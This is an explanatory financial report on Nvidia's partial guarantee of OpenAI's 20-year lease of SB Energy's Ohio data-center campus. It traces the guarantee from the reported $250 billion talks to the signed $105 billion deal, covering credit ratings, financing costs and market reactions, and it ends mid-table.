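# Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center: from the $250 billion talks to the $105 billion deal

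## What is the Ohio project, and what did Nvidia agree to?

On July 26, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could lease a 10-gigawatt data-center campus in Pike County, southern Ohio. On August 17, the companies signed a smaller deal, which caps Nvidia's guarantee at $105 billion and limits it to about the first half of the campus. In return, the site will run only on Nvidia hardware.

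The July figures are less firm than those in the final deal because they came from unnamed people describing talks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* reports that the parties had not settled terms, that the arrangement could still collapse, and that Nvidia was also discussing a separate plan, worth perhaps $350 billion, to finance the chips. GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* adds that the guarantee under discussion would have backed the construction debt and the lease, but not the chips.

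In their joint announcement of the August terms, which Nvidia (2026) published, the companies promise "credit support" but name no sum. The $105 billion figure comes from Nvidia's Form 8-K, the notice that a listed American company files with the securities regulator after a major event. According to The State of AI, Nvidia disclosed in that filing several "residual value guaranties" with the developer, which cover roughly 4.25 gigawatts of computing load and share a single cap.

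SB Energy, the developer, calls the site the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. It lies at and around the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium-enrichment plant in Piketon. Sources differ slightly on who owns the land the data center will occupy. In April, the U.S. Department of Energy said in *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) that it would be on land leased from the department. SB Energy said in a notice to the federal permitting council that the data-center complex would be on about 2,700 acres of neighboring private land. The August announcement says the campus spans both private and federal land, which is probably the safest description.

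### The four companies

OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for the whole campus, which is about 8 gigawatts of computing power. It will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and plans to use its revenue and money from investors (OpenAI, 2026).

SB Energy, the landlord, will build, own and operate the data center. It earned nearly all of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from selling electricity, and it did not yet have a data center in operation at the time of a recent filing, according to Quartr's summary.

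SB Energy is controlled by SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology and investment company run by Masayoshi Son. The two companies have undertaken to build at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation for the project. In January, SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy (Energy Connects, *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*, 2026), so OpenAI is a part owner of SB Energy as well as its tenant.

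Nvidia guarantees part of what SB Energy is due to receive under OpenAI's lease, is the exclusive supplier of the computing hardware, and agreed in August to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. SiliconANGLE also describes it as a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI is the only tenant of the two, though Nvidia's August announcement can suggest otherwise by describing Nvidia as "securing" capacity at the site. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, was chief executive at the signing. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Huang resigned in November and that Colette Kress, the finance chief who had signed the 8-K, became interim chief executive.

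### Land, power and shell

A large AI data center involves two purchases with very different lifespans. One is the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, which the industry calls land, power and shell. The other is the computers. SB Energy's part ends at the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers, and its customers bring the servers and chips. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay Nvidia published with the deal, bases its argument on this difference in lifespan, saying that one site can house several successive generations of chips over 20 years.

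According to the joint announcement, SB Energy will "build, own and operate the data center", while according to the essay, OpenAI will "build and operate" an "AI factory" at the same address. The split makes these descriptions consistent, since the data center is the powered building and "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for the working computer installation inside it. Nvidia's guarantee concerns the building and its power.

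A guarantee is useful because SB Energy must spend heavily on land, power and buildings years before OpenAI pays its first rent. Developers in that position borrow, often through project finance, in which the lender is repaid from one project's income and has a claim on that project but not on the owner's whole business. A lender on those terms cannot count on SoftBank to cover a shortfall in Ohio, so it depends on rent from OpenAI, the campus's only tenant.

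So the lender studies the tenant's credit. A credit rating is an agency's published grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many lenders offer low interest rates only to borrowers in the upper band of grades, called investment grade. Nvidia writes in its essay that leading AI labs may have fast-growing revenue and still lack "investment-grade financing capacity" for decades-long commitments.

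A guarantee is a promise by one company to pay if another fails to meet a specified obligation. It lets the lender rely on a company that is financially stronger than the tenant. The guarantor doesn't have to pay anything at signing, and never has to if the tenant meets its obligations. Nvidia's version is a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference if an asset or a lease turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. If the minimum were $100 and the actual value $70, the guarantor would owe $30. The Ohio terms are more complicated. Nvidia says its support includes defined portions of the lease and power payments and a residual-value commitment, and that this is well short of the site's full cost. The support takes effect in phases, as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030.

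OpenAI's lease covers all 8 gigawatts of computing power, but Nvidia's guarantee covers only the first 4.25. Nvidia alone can decide whether to extend its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, a little under half of the total.

### Ten gigawatts of supply, eight for the computers

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to supply roughly 750,000 American homes at any given moment, according to Energy Connects. Ten gigawatts would supply about 7.5 million.

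In their joint announcement, the companies say that at least 10 gigawatts of new generation "results in" 8 IT-gigawatts, meaning 8 gigawatts available to the computers themselves. They give only these totals and don't break down the difference. Some electricity goes to the fans, pumps and chillers that carry away the computers' heat, and some is lost as equipment steps the voltage down from transmission lines to something a server can use. Some of the gap may also be spare capacity for times when a plant is down for maintenance, since the 10 gigawatts counts what the plants could produce and not what the campus will draw. OpenAI's choice of cooling probably adds to the overhead. Instead of cooling towers, it plans closed-loop, air-cooled systems, which save water but generally use more electricity.

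Most of the conflicting numbers in press accounts come from mixing supply gigawatts with IT gigawatts. The "10-gigawatt data center" and the "8-gigawatt data center" are the same campus. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia is backing "the first 5GW". That figure appears to refer to supply, because 4.25 IT gigawatts would need about 5.3 gigawatts of supply at the campus-wide ratio.

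The remaining capacity, on which Nvidia holds its option, is reported as 3.75, 3.78 or 3.8 gigawatts. The companies use 3.75 in their joint announcement, as does Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from the developer's lawyers. The State of AI gives 3.8 in its account of the 8-K. The differences are immaterial and seem to come from rounding. The contracted total is 8,024 megawatts, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and a draft agreement from Pike County (2026) provides for up to seventeen buildings, which works out to exactly 472 megawatts each. Nine buildings then make 4,248 megawatts, or 4.25 gigawatts, and the other eight make 3,776, which rounds to 3.78 or 3.8 gigawatts. Subtracting 4.25 from a rounded total of 8 gives 3.75 instead. That the buildings are equal in size is an inference, but such an even division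 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The lease is for 20 years, according to OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy's lawyers and the first press report of the talks in June. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives 10 years, which is almost certainly a mistake.

### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- January 9: OpenAI (2026) announces its investment in SB Energy alongside SoftBank, and a lease on a 1.2-gigawatt data center that SB Energy will build, in Milam County, Texas. (Tom's Hardware later described Ohio as OpenAI's first site as a tenant, which overlooks this lease.)
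- March 20: The Department of Energy announces the Ohio project. Son and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, speak at a groundbreaking in Piketon, which Newsday (2026) covered.
- June 9: The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI is in talks to lease the campus, possibly with Nvidia's financial backing. Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) passes on the main points, among them a 20-year lease and a cost of at least $500 billion. Some outlets carried the story on June 10.
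- July 26: The Journal reports the $250 billion guarantee talks. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% late the next morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).
- August 14: The Journal reports that Nvidia has already cut the proposed guarantee, a step that Fortune (2026) notes in its account of the final deal.
- August 17: The companies sign and announce the deal, and Nvidia files its 8-K.
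- September 1: SB Energy makes public its paperwork for an initial public offering, a first sale of shares on the stock market, as Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported. In its prospectus, from which Renaissance Capital reproduces a passage, SB Energy lists Nvidia as both a "strategic investor" and "residual value guarantor".
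- November 17: Nvidia reports revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. By that date it had paid nothing under any of its guarantees. Their combined ceiling stood at $118 billion, with Ohio accounting for up to $105 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).
- November 18: Pike County officials date the draft terms that they propose to SB Energy, and invite public comment before any binding agreement.

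SB Energy might delay its IPO until December or next year, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Although a ceremony was held for the Ohio project in March, Quartr's summary of SB Energy's recent filing lists the capacity there as contracted but not under construction. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032, provided that the infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing are in place.

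## Why does OpenAI need another company's credit?

A bank that lends to SB Energy for the Ohio campus relies on OpenAI's rent for repayment, so it has to judge whether OpenAI will still be paying in the 2040s. Small yearly risks add up over a term that long. For example, a hypothetical tenant with a 1% chance of failing each year has about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly risk is 5%, the chance of lasting that long drops to about 36%.

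Lenders also judge a company differently from shareholders. If OpenAI becomes enormous, its shareholders get richer, but its lenders get back only their loans and the agreed interest. So lenders think mostly about what could go wrong. According to 用钱之道 (2026), in *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平*, a column on the Chinese portal Sina, bond investors care more about a company's age, the stability of its profits and the spending it has already committed to than about its valuation. OpenAI has been selling its products for longer than its rival Anthropic, but its profits and spending commitments are a problem.

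### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its costs are still about twice as high. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives an adjusted operating loss (one that leaves out certain costs) of $10.9 billion for the quarter, based on documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts, which 赵 (2026) details in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

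| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $3.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $2.60 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $2.09 |

The last column is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. The adjusted and audited figures aren't exactly comparable, but the trend is clear. OpenAI also owes no rent in Ohio until 2028, which gives it some time to become profitable.

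Press accounts often give a much larger loss for 2025, $38.5 billion. That loss is a poor measure of whether OpenAI can pay rent, because roughly $30 billion of it was a charge that involved no payment. Before OpenAI converted to a for-profit structure in 2025, its investors held convertible interests, which American accounting rules treat as a debt that grows with the company's valuation. When the valuation rose, OpenAI had to book the increase in that debt as a charge. People familiar with the accounts put the loss at about $8 billion, excluding this charge and other non-cash items. But that figure probably makes OpenAI's finances look better than they are, because the excluded items include computing that it paid for with credits from Microsoft, and it will need cash to pay rent in Ohio.

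More worrying for a lender, OpenAI is now missing its revenue targets, after beating its target for 2025, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. At the end of November its annualized revenue, the yearly total if sales continued at their current pace, was about $50 billion. That was no higher than two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The September figure was already $20 billion below earlier estimates, as Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported. A flat pace of $50 billion would still bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third quarter, so revenue would still be growing, but more slowly. The slowdown matters because OpenAI's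 commitments assume continued fast growth.

Investors have covered the losses so far. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had a little over $50 billion in assets, about half of it in cash, and early in 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round. It is now seeking up to $20 billion more at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI discussed higher figures for both in September. Twenty billion dollars would cover less than two quarters of losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI could probably raise more, but a lender can't count on that for 20 years. Investors would be least willing to put in money if OpenAI's sales were falling short, which is also when OpenAI would most need their money to pay the rent.

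### What OpenAI has already promised to buy

Lenders worry about OpenAI's other commitments because OpenAI must pay for them with the same cash it needs for the rent. In June, OpenAI was telling investors that it had committed about $600 billion to AI infrastructure through 2030, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). That is twelve years of revenue at the current pace. The figure predates the Ohio lease, so the total is probably higher now, although most of the Ohio rent is due after 2030.

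Other published totals overlap with this one, so adding them together would count the same spending twice. Nvidia puts OpenAI's "existing and planned" commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, rising to 16 if Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus, and values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing capacity, has $638 billion in unfulfilled contracts. The rating agency S&P attributes about half of that to OpenAI (董, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*). OpenAI's Oracle contracts alone, at roughly $320 billion, are more than six times its annualized revenue.

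### Credit rating and stock-market listing

OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. Without one, borrowing on the scale of the Ohio project is "expensive and, in places, impossible", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* (July 2026).

Bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for investment-grade credit ratings, according to a September Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). They want BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍, 2026). That rating would let OpenAI sell bonds to insurers, banks and other institutions that have to invest conservatively.

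Oracle has that rating at S&P, and the comparison shows how much the bankers are asking for. In the year to May 2026, Oracle made more than $20 billion in operating profit, with a margin above 30%. S&P still cut it to BBB- because of its heavy spending on data centers. Oracle has $168 billion in debt and another $260 billion in data-center lease obligations that don't appear on its balance sheet. To give OpenAI the same grade, an agency would have to decide that fast growth and a valuation near $1 trillion make up for its lack of profit. There is a case for this, since a company with such a valuation can sell shares to pay its creditors, but that protection would shrink quickly if investors changed their minds about AI.

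Anthropic's case suggests that OpenAI will have to wait for an investment-grade rating. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, yet the market expects it to get a rating in the BB range, just below investment grade, according to 用钱之道. An agency seems unlikely to rate OpenAI higher, since it lost far more on less revenue. Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026) reported that AIR Platforms, a small start-up that uses AI to rate companies, rated Anthropic investment grade in October but placed OpenAI below that level. A start-up's rating probably matters little to the relevant lenders, whose rules tend to refer to the large agencies.

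An initial public offering (IPO) would also help, because OpenAI would have to publish regular accounts, could raise money from many more investors, and would have a market price for its shares. According to 董, SoftBank had to cut a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found it hard to value a private company. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but on September 15 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027.

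Under the August deal, Nvidia's guarantee can end if OpenAI becomes creditworthy by itself, but SB Energy has to raise money for the first buildings well before then.

### What a guarantee is worth

Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion and repays it in equal yearly installments over 20 years. The rates below are illustrative and do not come from the Ohio deal.

| Illustrative interest rate | Yearly payment | Total paid over 20 years |
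|---|---|---|
| 6% | $8.7 billion | $174 billion |
| 7% | $9.4 billion | $189 billion |
| 9% | $11.0 billion | $219 billion |

Borrowing at 9% instead of 6% costs about $2.2 billion more each year and roughly $45 billion more over the whole term. The tenant pays most of this because the developer has to set a rent that covers its loan payments. If the rent leaves $8.7 billion a year for those payments, the developer can borrow $100 billion at 6% but only about $80 billion at 9%. It would then have to raise the other $20 billion from its shareholders or build less.

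The US government was paying 5.01% to borrow for ten years on December 4, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Private borrowers pay more, so 6% is a rate for a very strong company and perhaps a little optimistic for a 20-year construction project. The extra three points in the 9% rate cover the lender's expected losses. A lender that sees a 5% chance of default in any year, and expects to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, needs about three extra points to break even.

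A guarantee from a stronger company lets the lender drop some or all of that charge. The borrower may not keep the whole saving, because the guarantor takes on the risk and will usually want something in return. If the guarantor charged one percentage point a year on the outstanding loan, the borrower would pay 7% in total. Over the term, the borrower would save about $30 billion compared with borrowing alone, and the guarantor would collect about $13 billion. Nvidia also gets the exclusive right to supply the site, which could be worth far more to it than a fee.

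This arrangement moves the risk of OpenAI failing from the bank to Nvidia. It saves money overall only if Nvidia can carry that risk better than the bank can. There is a reasonable case that it can, at least in part. Nvidia knows how much computing OpenAI and its competitors are ordering, and it argues that it could find another tenant for the site among its many customers. A bank would struggle to do either. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia's other customers would want less capacity too.

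Anthropic's recent chip financing is an example of the price difference. According to 用钱之道, it arranged $60 billion in two layers. Broadcom, a chip company, guaranteed the $42 billion senior layer. The remaining $18 billion had no guarantee and carried a higher interest rate, 10%. This supports the idea that a guarantee lowers the rate, and it makes 9% look plausible for an AI company borrowing without one. But we can't tell how much of the gap came from Broadcom's guarantee, because the unguaranteed lenders were also second in line for repayment and would have demanded a higher rate for that anyway. The figures also deserve some caution, since the source is a column that takes them from other Chinese websites.

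Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is only partial, so lenders still bear some of the risk that OpenAI defaults. The interest rate they charge should fall between the rates Nvidia and OpenAI would each pay.

The guarantee also determines whether some lenders can lend at all. Many insurers and pension funds have rules that restrict them to investment-grade debt, however much interest a riskier borrower offers. These rules matter more as projects get larger. A developer looking for $1 billion may find enough lenders willing to take the risk for 9% or 10% interest, but one looking for many times that will probably need the restricted institutions too, because they hold so much of the money.

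### Leasing a site instead of renting from a cloud company

Until now, OpenAI has rented most of its computing from cloud companies, which own the data centers and the chips. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, about half of its total spending and more than its revenue. About $10.6 billion of that went toward research and development, probably mostly training models, and another $6 billion went toward serving customers.

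OpenAI was already relying on other companies' credit before the Ohio deal. When Oracle builds a data center for OpenAI, Oracle borrows the money, and its lenders mainly consider Oracle's ability to repay. OpenAI pays for that credit through the price of the computing. In Ohio, SB Energy owns the building, OpenAI controls the computers, and Nvidia supplies part of the credit that a cloud company would otherwise have provided.

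The cloud companies can lend only so much more credit in this way, and Oracle may be close to its limit. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it named OpenAI as a key credit risk and raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. S&P was concerned that Oracle would be left with data centers it couldn't fill if OpenAI got into trouble. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are less exposed because they could use spare capacity for their own work. SB Energy is in a weaker position than any of them because it has no computing work of its own, so its lenders have even more reason to want a guarantee.

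Press accounts describe control as OpenAI's main motive. A Reuters story carried by Aaj News, *Nvidia weighs $250bn backing for OpenAI data centre project* (2026), presented the Ohio deal as a way for OpenAI to gain control of infrastructure it has so far rented from cloud companies. Under the terms discussed in June, OpenAI would control the computing equipment at the site, according to Network World (2026). It could then decide when to replace its chips and how to divide them between training and serving customers. It could also use its own building designs. When OpenAI announced its partnership with SB Energy in January, it said the two would combine its in-house data-center design with SB Energy's construction and energy work.

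OpenAI says it is leasing the Ohio campus because it expects to need the capacity in the long term, to train frontier models and serve growing demand. Cost is probably a motive too, though OpenAI doesn't mention it. A cloud company's price includes its profit, so a customer that uses enough computing can save money by leasing a data center directly. But OpenAI then takes on risks that the cloud company used to carry. It has to pay for the chips, and it has promised 20 years of rent for a campus whose usefulness depends on what AI models will need in the 2040s.

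### Could OpenAI have done it alone?

In the essay it published with the deal, Nvidia argues that leading AI labs in general can't secure sites on their own because they "are growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". It says the large cloud companies can, because they have the balance sheets, construction experience and long-term contracts to do so.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it wants to present the guarantee as removing a bottleneck and not as subsidizing a customer. But the explanation holds up well on credit, where the missing rating, the continuing losses and the shrinking SoftBank loan all support it, and none of that evidence depends on Nvidia. Nvidia also writes that the labs are increasingly held back by a shortage of computing and not by a lack of customer demand. That claim is harder to accept, and it was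 easier to believe in August than it is now that OpenAI's sales are running nearly 20% below its projections. A shortage of computing could itself hold back sales, but a lender would want to see evidence of that.

The best evidence that OpenAI can do without another company's credit is its January lease on the 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, since the announcement doesn't mention a guarantor. Besides the investments from OpenAI and SoftBank, SB Energy raised $800 million in preferred equity at the time from Ares, an investment firm. OpenAI's own credit was apparently enough to get a large project started. That falls well short of showing it would have been enough in Ohio, because the Texas site is a fraction of the size and a press release can easily leave out credit support. Anthropic's $18 billion in unguaranteed debt also suggests that lenders will take the risk of an AI lab, but they charge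 about 10% for it, and in that case they were financing chips, not a building that takes decades to pay off.

OpenAI also had competition for the site. According to the Reuters story, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken in the preceding weeks to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had a say in who would get the power. Microsoft and Google could have offered a landlord their own strong credit. Even if OpenAI could have found lenders willing to finance the campus on its own credit, it might have lost the site while looking for them. This is an inference, since nobody has published what the other companies offered.

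The part of the campus that Nvidia hasn't agreed to support may be a better test of whether OpenAI needs another company's credit. If Nvidia doesn't extend its guarantee to that part, SB Energy will have to find lenders willing to rely on OpenAI's credit, or another company to provide a guarantee.

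## How did $250 billion in talks become a $105 billion guarantee?

In July, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for the whole Ohio campus. The one it signed in August covers about half, which accounts for most of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion. The rest comes from a smaller guarantee per gigawatt.

| Date (2026) | Sum | Part of the campus | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 26 | Roughly $250 billion | All 10 gigawatts of supply | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
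| August 14 | Less than $120 billion | First phase, about half | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
| August 17 | Up to $105 billion | 4.25 IT-gigawatts | Signed agreements, disclosed in Nvidia's filings |

### What the July reports said

Under the plan in the Journal's July report, Nvidia would back a set of financing vehicles, according to GovCon Wire. These are usually companies that exist only to borrow for a project and hold its assets. The guarantee would cover the construction debt and the lease but not the chips, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The whole project could cost more than $500 billion.

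It isn't clear what the $250 billion measured. SB Energy would use OpenAI's rent to repay the construction debt, so adding the full debt to the full rent would count much of the same money twice. If the figure meant 20 years of rent, those payments would repay a loan of only about $143 billion at an illustrative interest rate of 6%. If it meant the loan itself, SB Energy could have borrowed the full $250 billion on Nvidia's credit.

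For the same reason, the $250 billion isn't a good estimate of what the site would cost to build. Adding the $350 billion under discussion for chips gives $600 billion, but SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had earlier put the project's total cost at about $500 billion. Interest could explain the gap, or the two sums could be upper limits that the companies never expected to reach together.

The Journal attributed all of these details to unnamed people. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia, OpenAI and the Commerce Department did not respond to its questions, according to AAP's *Nvidia, OpenAI in talks for $250b data centre financing* (2026). Axios credits both the Journal and Bloomberg with reporting the talks, so Bloomberg is the best candidate for independent confirmation, but Axios doesn't make clear whether Bloomberg had its own sources for the $250 billion. Most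 other coverage repeated the Journal's report, so the number of articles about the guarantee is little evidence that the figure was well founded.

OpenAI's talks with SB Energy seem to have been further along than its talks with Nvidia. The Journal described the lease discussions as advanced, while the terms of the guarantee were still open. The Information had already connected Nvidia with the project in June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the discussions, according to Reuters, but the Journal reported the details that moved the market.

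The signed deal later confirmed the July report's main points. Nvidia agreed to back OpenAI's lease with SB Energy, and the guarantee excludes the chips. But Nvidia mentions no earlier figure in its joint announcement or in its essay on the deal, so the claim that it considered $250 billion still comes only from unnamed sources.

### How investors reacted on July 27

The Journal published its report on a Sunday. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell $10.33, or 4.99%, to close at $196.51, according to HDFC Sky's *Nvidia Shares Slide Nearly 5% as WSJ Reports $250-bn OpenAI Financing Talks* (2026). That took roughly $250 billion off Nvidia's market value, and Apple overtook it as the world's most valuable company.

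Investors lost about as much as the guarantee was worth, by coincidence. If they were reacting only to the guarantee's direct cost, a loss that large would mean they expected Nvidia to pay all of it soon and get nothing in return. That would be far too pessimistic, since Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI defaulted and would gain chip sales if it didn't. Some investors were probably reacting to what the talks implied about demand for AI. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, called the guarantee as much a reminder of "funding strain" as a sign of demand, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*. If customers can't finance their own data centers, Nvidia's future sales are less certain, which could reduce its value by much more than the expected cost of one guarantee.

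The price of insuring Nvidia's debt with credit default swaps also rose. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. The annual fee on five-year Nvidia swaps rose about 0.14 percentage points to 0.82% of the debt insured, according to Longport, which cites ICE Data Services. Insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt would cost about $82,000 a year, up from roughly $68,000. These are prices from during the trading day, not closing prices.

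The rise was the largest in a single day since the swaps began trading actively in November 2025, but that was only about eight months earlier. The fee was still low, at 0.82%. If a default would cost lenders 60 cents on the dollar, that corresponds to about a 1.4% chance of default each year, up from 1.1% before the rise. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of swaps charge for taking on risk as well as for the losses they expect.

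Five-year swaps also cover only a small part of the period that matters for the Ohio project. A contract bought in July 2026 ends in 2031, about three years after the first building is due to open. It protects the buyer if Nvidia defaults before then, but not if OpenAI stops paying rent in 2040 and Nvidia then defaults.

There is good evidence that the fall in the shares was specific to Nvidia. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 0.02% that day, while one that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 lost only 0.31%, according to *NVIDIA's $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop Splits the Tape*. But the Ohio talks may not have been the only cause, because investors were also reacting to other large commitments. Late on the previous Friday, Nvidia had announced an AI initiative with the Korean conglomerate SK Group that it valued at more than $500 billion, along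 with a $1 billion investment in the Korean internet company Naver. On Monday it announced a partnership with the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, reportedly worth $5 billion. Morningstar's *Nvidia* describes the fall as "presumably" a reaction to the Ohio report. It also describes the shares as undervalued and argues that such guarantees would help Nvidia sell more equipment.

Investors were already nervous about spending on AI. Technology shares had been falling since Alphabet and Tesla published their results on July 23, according to MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026). The prices of credit default swaps on Oracle, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and several other companies had also recently reached record highs, according to Financial Times data cited in fnnews' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026). MSCI nevertheless calls the response in credit markets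 muted, which is consistent with those records because a swap's price can reach a record and still be low. The Ohio report probably caused much of Nvidia's fall that Monday, but investors were already unusually ready to worry about large AI commitments.

### The cut in August

On August 10, Huang declined to answer a question about the reported guarantee, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*. The same day, Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computing. Its shares still fell 2.9%, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026).

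Four days later, the Journal reported that Nvidia now expected to guarantee less than $120 billion at first, for the first phase only, as summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI was still negotiating a lease on the whole campus, so the smaller guarantee did not reduce the size of the project. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) puts the first phase at roughly 5 of the 10 gigawatts, with financing for the rest to be considered later.

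The Journal's sources said Nvidia made the change because investors had raised concerns about its exposure to large financing commitments. These sources were probably close to the negotiations, and their account is the only direct evidence of the motive. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, similarly told Patrizio that the risk to Nvidia's balance sheet was making investors "very nervous". Howard's view is plausible, but it is an outsider's interpretation and doesn't independently confirm their account.

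The order of events is weaker evidence than it might seem that Nvidia cut the guarantee because its share price fell, though The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* treats this as obvious. The shares had probably recovered before the public knew about the cut. They traded at around $225 on August 17, about 14% above their July 27 close. August 17 was the first full trading day after the Journal's report, and a 14% rise in one day would have been major news. If Nvidia was responding to investors, it was probably responding to what they told the company as well as to the share price.

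Nvidia also had reasons to split the guarantee that had little to do with investors. The buildings covered by the signed guarantee are due to open in phases between 2028 and 2030. By waiting, Nvidia can see whether SB Energy builds on schedule and whether OpenAI's finances improve before it commits to the second half. Some people inside Nvidia may have wanted a smaller commitment anyway. The Next Web notes that an earlier plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI stalled after some people at Nvidia expressed doubts. Investor pressure probably contributed to the cut and may have decided its timing, but the only evidence that it was the main cause comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources.

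The Journal's sources may have meant "less than $120 billion" as a rounded upper limit on terms the companies had already agreed, in which case the $105 billion in the signed deal was not a second cut. Patrizio's article, dated August 21, still gives the earlier figure of less than $120 billion.

The signed terms seem to have reassured investors, or at least not to have alarmed them. State of AI describes the shares as near a record on the day of the signing, although $225 was still about 5% below the 52-week high that HDFC Sky had reported in July. State of AI argues that $105 billion came as a relief because investors were comparing it with the $250 billion they had feared. That seems right, since the guarantee would have looked very large next to Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees. It was at least 30 times as large as all of them combined. Those guarantees covered data-center leases for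 smaller cloud companies and came to at most $3.5 billion in total, according to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed on August 26.

### How large was the cut?

Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, compares the two sums. The $145 billion difference is accurate, but it combines changes in how much of the campus Nvidia covers and how much it guarantees per gigawatt. Dividing each sum by the computing capacity it covers separates these two changes.

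| | July talks | Signed deal | Signed rate applied to the whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | About $250 billion | $105 billion | About $198 billion |
| IT-gigawatts | 8 | 4.25 | 8 |
| Sum per IT-gigawatt | About $31 billion | About $24.7 billion | About $24.7 billion |

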